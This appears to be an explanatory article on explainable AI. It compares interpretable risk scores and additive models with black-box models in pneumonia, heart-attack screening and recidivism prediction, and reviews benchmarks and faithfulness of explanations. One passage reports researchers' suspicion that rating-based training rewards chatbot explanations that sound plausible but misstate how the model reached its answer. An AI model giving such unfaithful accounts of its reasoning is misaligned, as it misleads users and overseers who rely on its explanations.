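# Explainability, Performance and Human Preferences in Deployed AI Systems

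## What explainability, performance and alignment mean here

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. At first this was hardly a separate problem. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, ran on rules written by people and could list the rules behind any diagnosis. But such systems were expensive to build and failed easily on real cases, and machine learning displaced them. In machine learning, engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a large set of examples, instead of writing the rules themselves. The resulting models often perform much better, but often nobody can say how they arrive at an answer.

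It is natural to think that an AI system must lose some performance to be understandable. Hospitals, courts, banks and chatbot companies have all had to decide whether that is true and, if so, how much performance to give up. They also have to decide what an after-the-fact explanation is worth, and whether an understandable system is more likely to do what people want.

### A points score and a neural network

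When a hospital admits a patient with pneumonia, the doctor has to judge how likely the patient is to die within the month. One common aid is CURB-65, a score with five lines:

| Finding on admission | Points |
|---|---|
| Confusion | 1 |
| Blood urea above 7 mmol/l | 1 |
| 30 or more breaths a minute | 1 |
| Low blood pressure (below 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic) | 1 |
| Age 65 or over | 1 |

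Among the patients whose data the designers used to develop the score, 0.7% of those with no points died, compared with 17% of those with three points and 57% of those with all five.

CURB-65 is an *interpretable model*, which means its form is simple enough that people can see how it computes its output. Some writers say "glass-box" instead, as in *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). A doctor can see which findings produced the total, redo the sum if someone mistyped the patient's age, and notice what the score leaves out, such as the chest X-ray. There is no single test for whether a model is interpretable, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) treats interpretability as specific to each field. Usually it means that the designer has constrained the model's form, for instance by limiting it to the few items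 a person can hold in mind at once.

Changi Kim, Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues used a different method to make the same prediction. Medical Dialogues' *Deep-learning model using chest radiograph predicts 30-day mortality* reports that their model is a neural network that works from the patient's first chest X-ray. This type of network takes the brightness values of the image, multiplies and adds them through many layers using numbers set during training, and produces an estimated risk of death. Every step is arithmetic, but there are far too many steps for anyone to follow how the image leads to the estimate, which makes the network a *black box*.

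Rudin also calls a model a black box when it is merely secret. If a company sold CURB-65 without disclosing the table above, the score would be a black box to the doctors who bought it. Publishing the table would solve the problem, but the network would be no easier to follow if its internal numbers were published.

People can ask for a *post-hoc explanation* of the network's output, which a separate method, or the model itself in words, produces after training. For an X-ray, this might be a heat map that colours the regions with the most influence on the estimate. For a model with named inputs, it is often a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its contribution. A chatbot can write a paragraph about why it answered as it did. Post-hoc explanations are attractive because they leave the black box unchanged, so it loses no accuracy.

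### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

However, a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output, from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. The difference hardly arises with CURB-65, because the list of points is the computation, but an explanation of the X-ray network's output can be convincing without being faithful at all.

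*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives two invented examples, one of an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful and one of an explanation that is faithful but implausible. In the first, a hospital trains a language model on old medical records to predict epilepsy. The model's explanation cites the patient's white-cell count and serotonin level, and the physician accepts the prediction because the explanation makes medical sense. The explanation is unfaithful because the prediction is actually based on the number of days since the last visit and the weekday of the appointment. In the second, a pupil asks a language model for the value of 5!. If the model has memorised the answer, a faithful explanation would state that, but it would be useless to the pupil, who needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that which quality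 matters depends on the purpose, and that the physician needs faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject asking people whether an explanation seems right, because people who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether users make better decisions with the explanation than without it. If a tool highlighted random meaningful words whenever the model was correct and random punctuation marks whenever it was wrong, users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model works.

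A simple software error can make explanations unfaithful. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports one involving LIME, a popular method that fits a small, simple model to a black box's behaviour around one case. Reading the obvious entry in LIME's output reversed every explanation, so that a factor which raised the prediction appeared to lower it. The researchers caught the error during development and now check for it by running LIME on a black box whose output they know rises with one input. Without such a check, a reversed explanation is hard to tell from a correct one.

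Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs, rather than demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. They also want the same scrutiny for models advertised as interpretable by design, since that claim needs testing too. Measuring the degree of faithfulness is still hard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with researchers relying on indirect tests that make different assumptions and whose results can change with the task and the model.

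### Counting pairs

In disputes about risk models, "performance" mostly means accuracy, usually measured by the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, as *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* defines it for medical tests.

AUC measures how well a score ranks patients who died above patients who survived. In an imaginary group of six pneumonia patients, two died, with CURB-65 scores of 4 and 2, and four survived, with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Matching each patient who died with each survivor makes eight pairs. The patient who died with a score of 4 ranks above all four survivors. The patient who died with a score of 2 ranks above two survivors, ties with one and ranks below one. Counting the tie as half, CURB-65 orders 6.5 of the 8 pairs correctly, so its AUC is about 0.81. Random ranking would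 give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The X-ray network, a black box, reached an AUC between 0.77 and 0.80 on patients from several institutions. Medical Dialogues also reports that, when both models were set to flag the same share of the patients who went on to die, the network correctly predicted survival for 61% to 69% of the survivors, compared with 44% to 58% for CURB-65.

However, AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If a model halved every patient's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same, but the percentages would mislead doctors who read them. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, a review, reports a higher AUC of 0.83 for the same network but adds that its estimated risks were poorly calibrated on outside test groups, meaning they did not match the death rates there.

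The *accuracy gap* is the difference in predictive performance between the best black box and the best interpretable model on the same data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports a gap of typical size. Its black box had an AUC of 0.917, while an interpretable model that adds up one curve for each input had an AUC of 0.900. This means that in a thousand random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box ranks the positive case higher in about seventeen more pairs than the interpretable model does.

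### Other things a readable model can cost

Some of the dispute about the trade-off comes from people talking about different costs. Accuracy on a fixed task is only one of them.

Performance can also mean range of abilities. CURB-65 only scores the severity of pneumonia, whereas a large language model can translate, write code and answer questions about pneumonia. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for image recognition and language processing, but got adequate results only with neural networks that found their own features. For tasks like these, there may be no accuracy gap to calculate because no readable model is good enough for the comparison.

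Speed and computing requirements are also separate considerations. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that those that explicitly search for the most compact model took significantly longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax". For a hospital, this extra time comes only once, before it uses the model, whereas post-hoc explanations can add time at every use. Ramachandram and colleagues give the example of a radiologist reading a stroke patient's scan, when minutes matter and a full explanation of the system's output would delay treatment.

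A readable score also depends on expert labour, because someone has to know which five findings to put in it. Comparisons of finished models don't show this work. Doctors had suspected that CURB-65 works less well in older people, and *Development and validation of a new scoring system for prognostic prediction* looked for better variables in 872 hospital patients aged 65 or over. The new score kept confusion and urea (with a different cut-off), dropped the rest, and added low blood oxygen, low albumin and whether the patient was bedridden. It is about as easy to read as CURB-65, but its AUC was 0.809 against 0.672, and it held up in a second group of 1,158 patients. The 0.809 should not be compared with the X-ray network's figures, since the patients differ. But anyone who had compared a black box only with CURB-65 in these patients would have blamed readability for a shortfall that came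 from the choice of variables.

### The downward-sloping curve

The popular picture of the trade-off comes from a military funding programme. On 10 August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals on explainable AI. Its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning the most accurate and decision trees the most explainable. The next day the programme manager, David Gunning (2016), showed prospective applicants a plot of this tension in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The vertical axis was accuracy and the horizontal axis was explainability, and the families of techniques sloped down from neural networks at the top left to decision trees at the bottom right.

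The plot was an illustration with no numbers on either axis, and the slide carried the label "Explainability (notional)". In 2019, Gunning and Aha still called it a "notional graph" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Rudin reprinted it as a fictional depiction and objected that no experiment had produced it. DARPA included the slope to show the problem it hoped to solve by funding techniques that would be easier to explain and stay accurate. Ramachandram and colleagues still printed a figure of the trade-off in their white paper nine years after DARPA's slide.

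DARPA and much of the machine-learning literature accept a trade-off between explainability and performance, on the grounds that a model simple enough to read is too simple to be the most accurate. Rudin and others argue that this trade-off doesn't show up much in practice, at least when the data are tables of meaningful variables, and they want readable models to be the default.

*Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off between performance and explainability as contentious. Crook and colleagues make it more tractable by stating the claim precisely: for *some* real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable. A reader can therefore accept the claim for image recognition but reject it for pneumonia scores.

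### Three readings of "what people want"

A system is *aligned with human preferences* when it does what people want. Different ways of finding out what people want can give different answers.

The most direct way to judge what people prefer is to go by what they say they want, which often includes an explanation. Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that errs 2% of the time and explains nothing, and a physician who errs 15% of the time and can explain every decision. They write that most stakeholders would hesitate to trust the tool. They cite no survey for this, and the answer probably depends a good deal on how the question is worded. A patient who hears that the explanations come with 13 more wrong diagnoses per hundred may well answer differently.

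Chatbot developers mostly rely on ratings instead. They show people outputs, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. The outputs include explanations, which people can judge only by what they see. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that such training rewards plausible explanations and may make them less faithful. Expert raters may not prevent this. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research by Han and others (2023) in which domain experts trusted explanations that matched their prior knowledge, while laypeople's trust depended on how faithful the explanations were. The physician in the epilepsy example would presumably have rated the white-cell explanation highly.

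The most demanding reading is informed endorsement, which is what people would accept if they understood the system and its effects. The same physician would surely reject the prediction if she learned that it depended on the weekday of the appointment, but she could learn that only from a faithful explanation or an independent test of the model. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would lead her to endorse the system on a false understanding of it. But understanding how a system works is only part of being well informed. A patient might say he wants every decision explained, give his highest ratings to short, confident answers, and then choose the black box after seeing the error rates.

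## Pneumonia and heart attacks: medical risk models that people can read

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why and tests whether a newer kind of readable model would have let the researchers avoid choosing between accuracy and readability.

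The project aimed to cut costs by admitting fewer patients without increasing deaths. Doctors would admit patients with a high predicted risk and treat the others at home, which is cheaper, and safer for people who don't need a hospital. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, much higher than the 0.77 for logistic regression, a traditional method that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. On a second dataset the network was ahead by only about 0.02.

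### Why asthma seemed to lower the risk

One of the other methods in the comparison produced if-then rules, which were less accurate than the network but which people could read. One rule gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This is medically backwards, but it was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually put asthmatics with pneumonia straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

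The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have corrected this by, for example, retraining it without the asthmatic patients or removing asthma from its inputs, but they worried about similar patterns that they didn't know of. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. Someone could test for this by changing "pregnant" from no to yes and watching the estimated risk, but only if they already suspected the pattern. So the project went ahead with logistic regression. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but people could see the weight and change it.

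The rules and the logistic regression both contained the asthma pattern, even though people could read them. Readability only allowed people to find the pattern, and they recognised it because it contradicted what doctors knew. A harmful pattern that looked medically sensible would have been much easier to miss.

The worry about unknown patterns seems justified. When Caruana and colleagues trained their newer model on the old data, it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for patients with a history of chest pain. They suspect the same cause, since such patients may get care earlier and more aggressively. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, suggests that the 1990s network had also learned the chest-pain pattern, and that nobody knew because the rule-based system had no rule about chest pain.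 This is a reasonable inference, but it is based on the data and not on a test of the network.

### A model made of curves

The data for the newer model came from the second dataset, where the network's lead had been small. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, with 46 facts about each patient. Caruana and colleagues trained several models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also tried a larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. These are the AUCs on the test patients:

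| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single features only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (adds small models one after another, each correcting the last) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

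The best readable model beat both black boxes on pneumonia and was 0.0002 behind the better one on readmission. The table includes no neural network, but one would have scored around 0.86, level with the additive model, if the old network's lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression is a fair guide. The pneumonia test set probably contained fewer than 500 deaths, so differences of under 0.01 may be partly due to chance. Caruana and colleagues give no result for an additive model on the dataset where the network led by 0.09, so readers can't tell from their paper how much of that gap came from requiring a readable model and how much from the inflexibility of logistic regression.

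The model in the third row is a *generalized additive model* with pairs. Its whole computation is one sum:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + (a few chosen pair terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂))

Here x₁, x₂, … are the patient's values, such as age or temperature. β₀ is the intercept, the starting score for every patient. Each f is a curve that turns one value into points, positive if the value raises the risk and negative if it lowers it. The *log-odds* is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, and a total score s converts to a probability as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 means a risk of 50%, and −2.2 means about 10%, close to the average in these data.

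Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. In the pneumonia model, risk is flat from age 18 to 50, climbs slowly until 66 and then quickly until 90, where it levels off. CURB-65 has only a single step at 65. In the 1990s, medical experts divided age into ten bands to help logistic regression fit such shapes, and did the same for the other continuous measurements. Training the additive model on the banded values instead of the raw ones lowered its AUC by about 0.01, most of its lead over logistic regression.

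A pair term covers cases where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Cancer, for instance, adds the most risk for the youngest patients in the data. Each pair term is a grid that people can view as a coloured map. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs, and the pneumonia model uses ten of them. It leaves out terms with three or more features, which would be harder to draw. An additive model can therefore be less accurate than a black box, which can combine any number of features.

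The usual modern version is the *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM, which Microsoft Research distributes as free software. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it fits the curves:

1. The program starts with flat curves and takes the first feature, say age. It fits a very small decision tree that uses only age to the errors of the current predictions, and adds a little of the tree's output to the age curve.
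2. It moves to the next feature and does the same with the errors that remain. After the last feature it returns to age, and it goes round like this many times.
3. It then looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining errors, and adds the best pairs as grids.
4. It repeats the process on different subsamples of the data and averages the resulting curves.

The slow rotation keeps two related features, such as two measures of kidney function, from distorting each other's curves too badly. Averaging makes the curves steadier, and the spread between subsamples shows where the data are thin. In the pneumonia model, the risk appears to drop after age 100, but the error bars there are wide because so few patients are that old, and Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably not real. After training, the software stores each curve as a table and no longer uses the trees. To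 score a patient, it looks up one number per term and adds them.

These models get harder to read as the number of terms grows. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could go through in an afternoon, but the readmission model has more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the terms for each patient by how much they add to the patient's predicted risk. For one patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93%, the top terms showed many recent hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. Sorting explains individual predictions well, but it is less useful for finding other dangerous patterns like the one involving asthma, because a pattern that affects a small group could be too far down the list for anyone to read it.

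### Deleting the asthma term

Suppose that an additive model has an intercept of −2.0, and that a patient gets +0.8 for age and −0.3 for asthma, with all other terms at zero. The model's owner can leave the asthma term alone, delete it, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk:

| Version of the model | Total score | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | −2.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = −1.5 | 18% |
| Asthma term deleted | −2.0 + 0.8 = −1.2 | 23% |
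| Asthma term redrawn as +0.3 | −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.9 | 29% |

If the hospital admits everyone with a risk above 20%, the patient goes home under the first version and gets a bed under the other two.

Whether the edit is right depends on what the hospital uses the model for. −0.3 is correct for forecasting how many pneumonia patients will die under the hospital's present care, and deleting the term makes that forecast worse. But −0.3 is wrong for deciding whom to admit, because that decision depends on how patients would do without intensive care, and the data contain few asthmatics who went without it.

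However, setting the asthma term to zero is probably wrong as well, because it treats asthmatics as average, and Caruana and colleagues write that they have a much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. Redrawing the curve is closer to the truth, but a doctor has to supply the number because it can't be estimated from the data. The usual accuracy test can't show which model is safer, because the test patients went through the same hospitals. On their records, the unedited model would probably look slightly better, even though it is more dangerous.

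It is also hard to be sure that an edit has removed the whole pattern. The pneumonia data list wheezing and chronic lung disease separately from asthma, and if asthmatics often wheeze, the wheezing curve may also reflect some of the benefit of intensive care. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the other curves, and that nobody should interpret the curves as showing causal effects.

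Some odd shapes come from the way staff recorded the data. The heart-rate curve shows nothing useful between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients the entry was 0, apparently because staff entered 0 whenever the rate was normal or they had not measured it. Other shapes are harder to explain. Risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86, which might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, doctors treating the very old differently, or just noise. Smoothing out every surprising shape could remove real effects. For chest pain and chronic lung disease, Caruana and colleagues propose investigating first and editing the model only if their suspicions are confirmed.

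### Past heart attacks in a telephone survey

Caruana and colleagues worked before the latest black-box models existed. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) updated the comparison with data from 442,067 people who answered a US government telephone health survey in 2022. The task was to use people's other answers to identify the 25,108 who reported having had a heart attack.

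They trained ten kinds of classifier: two versions of logistic regression, a random forest, three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), an EBM, a small neural network and two *tabular foundation models*, TabPFN v2 and TabICL. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. When given a new table in which some rows have known answers, it predicts the answers for the other rows without further training.

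Before the comparison, Bin Tareaf and colleagues fixed a margin of 0.005 AUC, or five pairs in a thousand. If they could show statistically that the EBM was no more than 0.005 behind a rival, they would count it as "non-inferior" to that rival. Setting the margin in advance prevents researchers from looking at the gap first and then declaring it small. These are the AUCs for six of the ten models:

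| Model | All 39 inputs | Without two leaked inputs | Only 15 inputs that people can report themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

The EBM was non-inferior to every other model on every set of inputs. Without the two leaked inputs, the best black-box model outperformed it by 0.001.

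The two leaked inputs mattered far more than the choice of model: whether the person had been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease, and whether they had had a chest CT scan. Both often follow from heart trouble that doctors already know about, so they partly reveal the answer the model is supposed to predict. Many earlier studies of this survey had reported AUCs near 0.89. Removing the two inputs lowered every model's AUC by 0.049 to 0.051, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst of the ten models. Removing previous stroke as well lowered it by about another 0.008. With the full set of inputs, any type of model would have looked impressive but had little ability to find people who don't yet know they are ill.

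Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that transparency did not measurably reduce performance. This is right for their survey, but the survey is a weak test of additive models. Plain logistic regression scored only 0.0035 below the leader, so little in the answers seems to require a flexible model. If a linear model does nearly as well as the rest, an additive model that can also fit curves will too. The outcome is also limited because people reported their own past heart attacks. The models therefore did not predict future ones, and anyone whose heart attack was fatal is missing. The researchers also tested the models, without retraining, on 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. Every model lost less than 0.002, and the black boxes were about as robust as the EBM.

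The models differed greatly in speed. To score 88,413 people, the EBM took 0.1 seconds, TabPFN v2 took about 11 minutes and TabICL about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. Nineteen minutes is acceptable for an annual survey but would be a problem for a service that has to respond immediately. However, the researchers did not optimise the foundation models for speed, and newer ones can process the training rows once and save the results. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on a later version of TabPFN, gives a time of well under a second for scoring new rows after that first step.

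The foundation models were clearly better at first on one measure, how closely estimated risks matched observed rates. Their average error was about one percentage point, compared with 23 to 29 points for the EBM and the other conventional models. Those larger errors came from the common practice of weighting rare cases more heavily in training so that they have more influence on the model. Without this weighting, the EBM's error fell to 0.3 points, and a standard correction after training also fixed the problem. A doctor who read every curve of the uncorrected EBM could still have been badly misled about how likely a heart attack was.

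### Missing women's heart attacks

A screening programme calls in people whose predicted risk is above a cut-off. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set the cut-off to catch 85% of past heart attacks overall. At that cut-off, the EBM caught 89.0% of past heart attacks in men but only 75.4% in women. Averaged over five training runs, the gap was 12.8 percentage points. XGBoost, a black-box model, had nearly the same gap, at 12.7 points.

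The obvious repair is the one from the pneumonia case: delete the terms for sex. The researchers tried this and several alternatives.

| Model and repair | Gap in detection between men and women | People without a heart attack whom the model correctly clears |
|---|---|---|
| EBM, no repair | 12.8 points | 67.9% |
| EBM, sex terms deleted | 4.3 points | 64.8% |
| EBM, sex terms edited and a separate intercept for each sex | 1.0 point | 66.4% |
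| EBM, a separate cut-off for each sex | 1.3 points | 66.3% |
| XGBoost, a separate cut-off for each sex | 1.1 points | 66.4% |

Deleting the terms left a third of the gap in place and produced the most false alarms. Other answers also differ between men and women and carry much of the same information. The wheezing example had the same problem, but here the researchers could measure it.

Editing the curves and giving each sex its own intercept worked well. But adding a constant to every woman's score has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for women, which can be done without access to the model's internals. XGBoost with separate cut-offs achieved the same result. The advantage of the EBM is that its owner can record, share and undo every edit, and can see from the pair terms that sex interacted with age, general health and smoking. Its contributions are also exact, so Bin Tareaf and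 colleagues could use them to check the explanations produced by post-hoc methods such as LIME.

No repair made the model equal in every respect. After the edit, the gap in false alarm rates between healthy women and healthy men fell from 14.1 percentage points to almost zero. But the gap between the sexes in the share of flagged people who had actually had a heart attack grew from 3.8 points to 7.0. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more for screening, and that decision can't be made from curves or AUCs. Differences between age groups were even harder to fix. Detection rates differed by almost 60 points, and closing that gap caused a great many false alarms.

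### Evidence from hundreds of tables

Two medical problems can't show what readable models cost in general. For that, researchers run many methods on many datasets.

Most results that favour readable models come from people who study or build such models. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, who tested seven additive models, two older readable methods and five black boxes on 20 datasets and found that the additive models had competitive accuracy. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce figures from the EBM software's own documentation. The EBM scored 0.928 and XGBoost 0.927 on predicting income from census data, both scored 0.981 on detecting card fraud, and the EBM scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851 on a small heart-disease dataset. When Liyanage and Thayasivam ran the EBM on heart disease themselves, they got 0.887, which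 shows how much results on small datasets can vary.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also built their own additive model, which finished in the top third of about 30 methods on a benchmark of 300 datasets. In 40 datasets, they then removed a region from the middle of the training data and tested the model on that region. Its accuracy fell less than LightGBM's, probably because smooth curves give sensible predictions across gaps in the data. This matters to hospitals because the mix of patients they treat can change. But the model includes a term for every pair of features, so 30 features give 435 pair terms, and it is debatable whether anyone could read it. Adding combinations of three features brought no clear benefit in their early experiments, which suggests that additive models don't lose much by stopping at pairs.

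*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared readable models on 216 datasets. It tested no black boxes, so it can't measure an accuracy gap, but it does show which readable model to put forward. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the EBM ranked first and linear models ranked near the bottom. On the 79 yes-or-no tasks, the EBM had a slight lead, and the order of the other models varied so much across datasets that the researchers found no stable ranking. Linear regression is therefore often too weak to represent readable models, as CURB-65 was for older patients.

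The best evidence for a gap comes from TabArena, a public leaderboard that its organisers keep updating. As *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) describes it, it has 51 hand-picked datasets. Thirty are yes-or-no tasks, scored by AUC, eight involve choosing between several categories, and thirteen involve predicting a number. The first edition, *TabArena* (2025), included the EBM. These are results for methods after tuning, with several tuned versions of each method combined:

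| Method | Elo | Average rank | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 8.5 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 9.9 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 11.6 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 13.4 | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1292 | 20.6 | 14.4% |

Elo is the rating system used in chess. TabArena treats each dataset as a match between two methods, and the method with the lower error wins. On the usual Elo scale, LightGBM's 240-point lead means it should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that readable models never lose accuracy on tabular data.

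But Elo counts only which method wins each match, not the margin. In the heart-attack study, logistic regression came ninth out of ten once the leaked inputs were removed, yet it was only 0.0035 behind the winner. If one method beat another by 0.001 on every dataset, its rating would be far higher, although few hospitals would notice the difference. Average rank has the same weakness, and it also depends on how many versions of each competing method are entered. TabArena enters many methods in default, tuned and combined versions, so CatBoost alone can push the EBM down three places.

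Improvability is more useful here because it measures how far apart the methods' errors are. It is the average share of a method's error that would disappear if one switched to the best method for each dataset. Suppose LightGBM has an AUC of 0.90 on some dataset, which is an error of 0.10 (1 minus the AUC). With the improvability figures in the table, the EBM would have an AUC of about 0.893. A difference of 240 Elo points and ten places in average rank therefore comes to roughly 0.007 in AUC. This conversion is rough because the averages include datasets that TabArena does not score by AUC, and the gap will be wider on some datasets and absent on others.

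### Tabular foundation models

Since then the black boxes have pulled further ahead. When Prior Labs released TabPFN-3.5, a tabular foundation model, in September 2026, it led TabArena. The standard version had an Elo of 1866 and a slower version that does more computation per prediction had 1910, while a tuned ensemble of LightGBM models had 1404. The table in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), published at the end of October, puts the standard version fourth out of 99, behind LimiX-2 and two versions of Kumo-Tabular, which are also tabular foundation models. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a newer version of LimiX-2 in first place in November, ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

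The EBM does not appear in Prior Labs' tables, but it can be compared with TabPFN-3.5 indirectly, through LightGBM. Cheng and colleagues give LightGBM an improvability of 17.1%, about twice its 2025 figure, because the best method on each dataset is now so much better. TabPFN-3.5's improvability is 7.6%. On the imaginary dataset where LightGBM scores 0.90 and the EBM about 0.893, TabPFN-3.5 would score about 0.910. That is around 0.017 above the EBM, more than three times the margin that Bin Tareaf and colleagues were willing to ignore. This estimate combines two sets of averages, so it could easily be off by half, but the true average gap is unlikely to be zero.

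These results may overstate how well the foundation models would perform in medical use. TabArena mostly tests methods on rows drawn at random from the same table as the training rows, whereas a hospital will use its model on next year's patients, or buy one trained at other hospitals. Prior Labs reports a benchmark on which carefully tuned conventional neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 when the test rows came from a later period or a new group, and on very large tables. TabPFN-3.5 matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. The experiment by Dimitriadis and colleagues suggests that additive models would close the gap with the foundation models under such conditions, but this remains unclear because the Prior Labs comparison did not include an EBM.

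Hospitals cannot yet tell in advance whether a foundation model will be more accurate on their data. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) examined hundreds of properties of the 51 TabArena datasets, such as the number of rows and how strongly the columns overlap. Only one was reliably linked to the advantage of foundation models over other methods, and it did not help to predict the winner on a dataset they had held back. They add that 51 datasets may be too few to find a pattern. For now, a hospital can learn the accuracy gap on its own patients only by training both kinds of model on their data and comparing them. Training an EBM takes minutes on many datasets, so adding one to the comparison takes little time. If the two tie, as the ten models nearly did in the heart-attack study, the hospital can use the readable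 one.

If the foundation model is more accurate, the hospital still has to ask where the extra accuracy comes from. The link between asthma and survival was a real pattern in the pneumonia data, and a model that used it would have had a higher AUC. In an EBM, a doctor can find the asthma curve and decide whether to keep it. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, which Prior Labs set before the model was given any of the hospital's data, and none of them is a weight for asthma. The hospital could remove the asthma column from the table, but it would first have to know that asthma was the problem.

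## Predicting re-arrest: a secret score and a three-line rule

Judges and parole boards in the United States often see a risk score before they set bail, pass sentence or release a prisoner. The score estimates how likely the person is to commit another crime. *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner et al., 2020) reports that some states use open scoring systems that anyone can add up, much like CURB-65, while others buy a commercial product.

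The best-known commercial product is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a software company now called equivant, released it in 1998. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, including whether their parents went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software produces two scores from 1 to 10, one for violent crime and one for crime in general. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

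### A formula that outsiders can't check

With 137 questions, COMPAS sounds as hard to follow as a neural network, but the company's own documentation describes something much simpler. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce its formula for the violence score, which amounts to this:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance

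Each w is a fixed weight, and the last three terms are subscales the software calculates from groups of answers. The formula is no harder to read than logistic regression. But equivant keeps secret both the weights and the way answers are turned into subscales, so a defence lawyer can't recalculate the score. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, concludes from the documentation that COMPAS would be an interpretable model if the company published it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, also class it as a black box because it is proprietary, not because it is complex. The secrecy protects the company's income, and there is no reason to think it makes the predictions more accurate.

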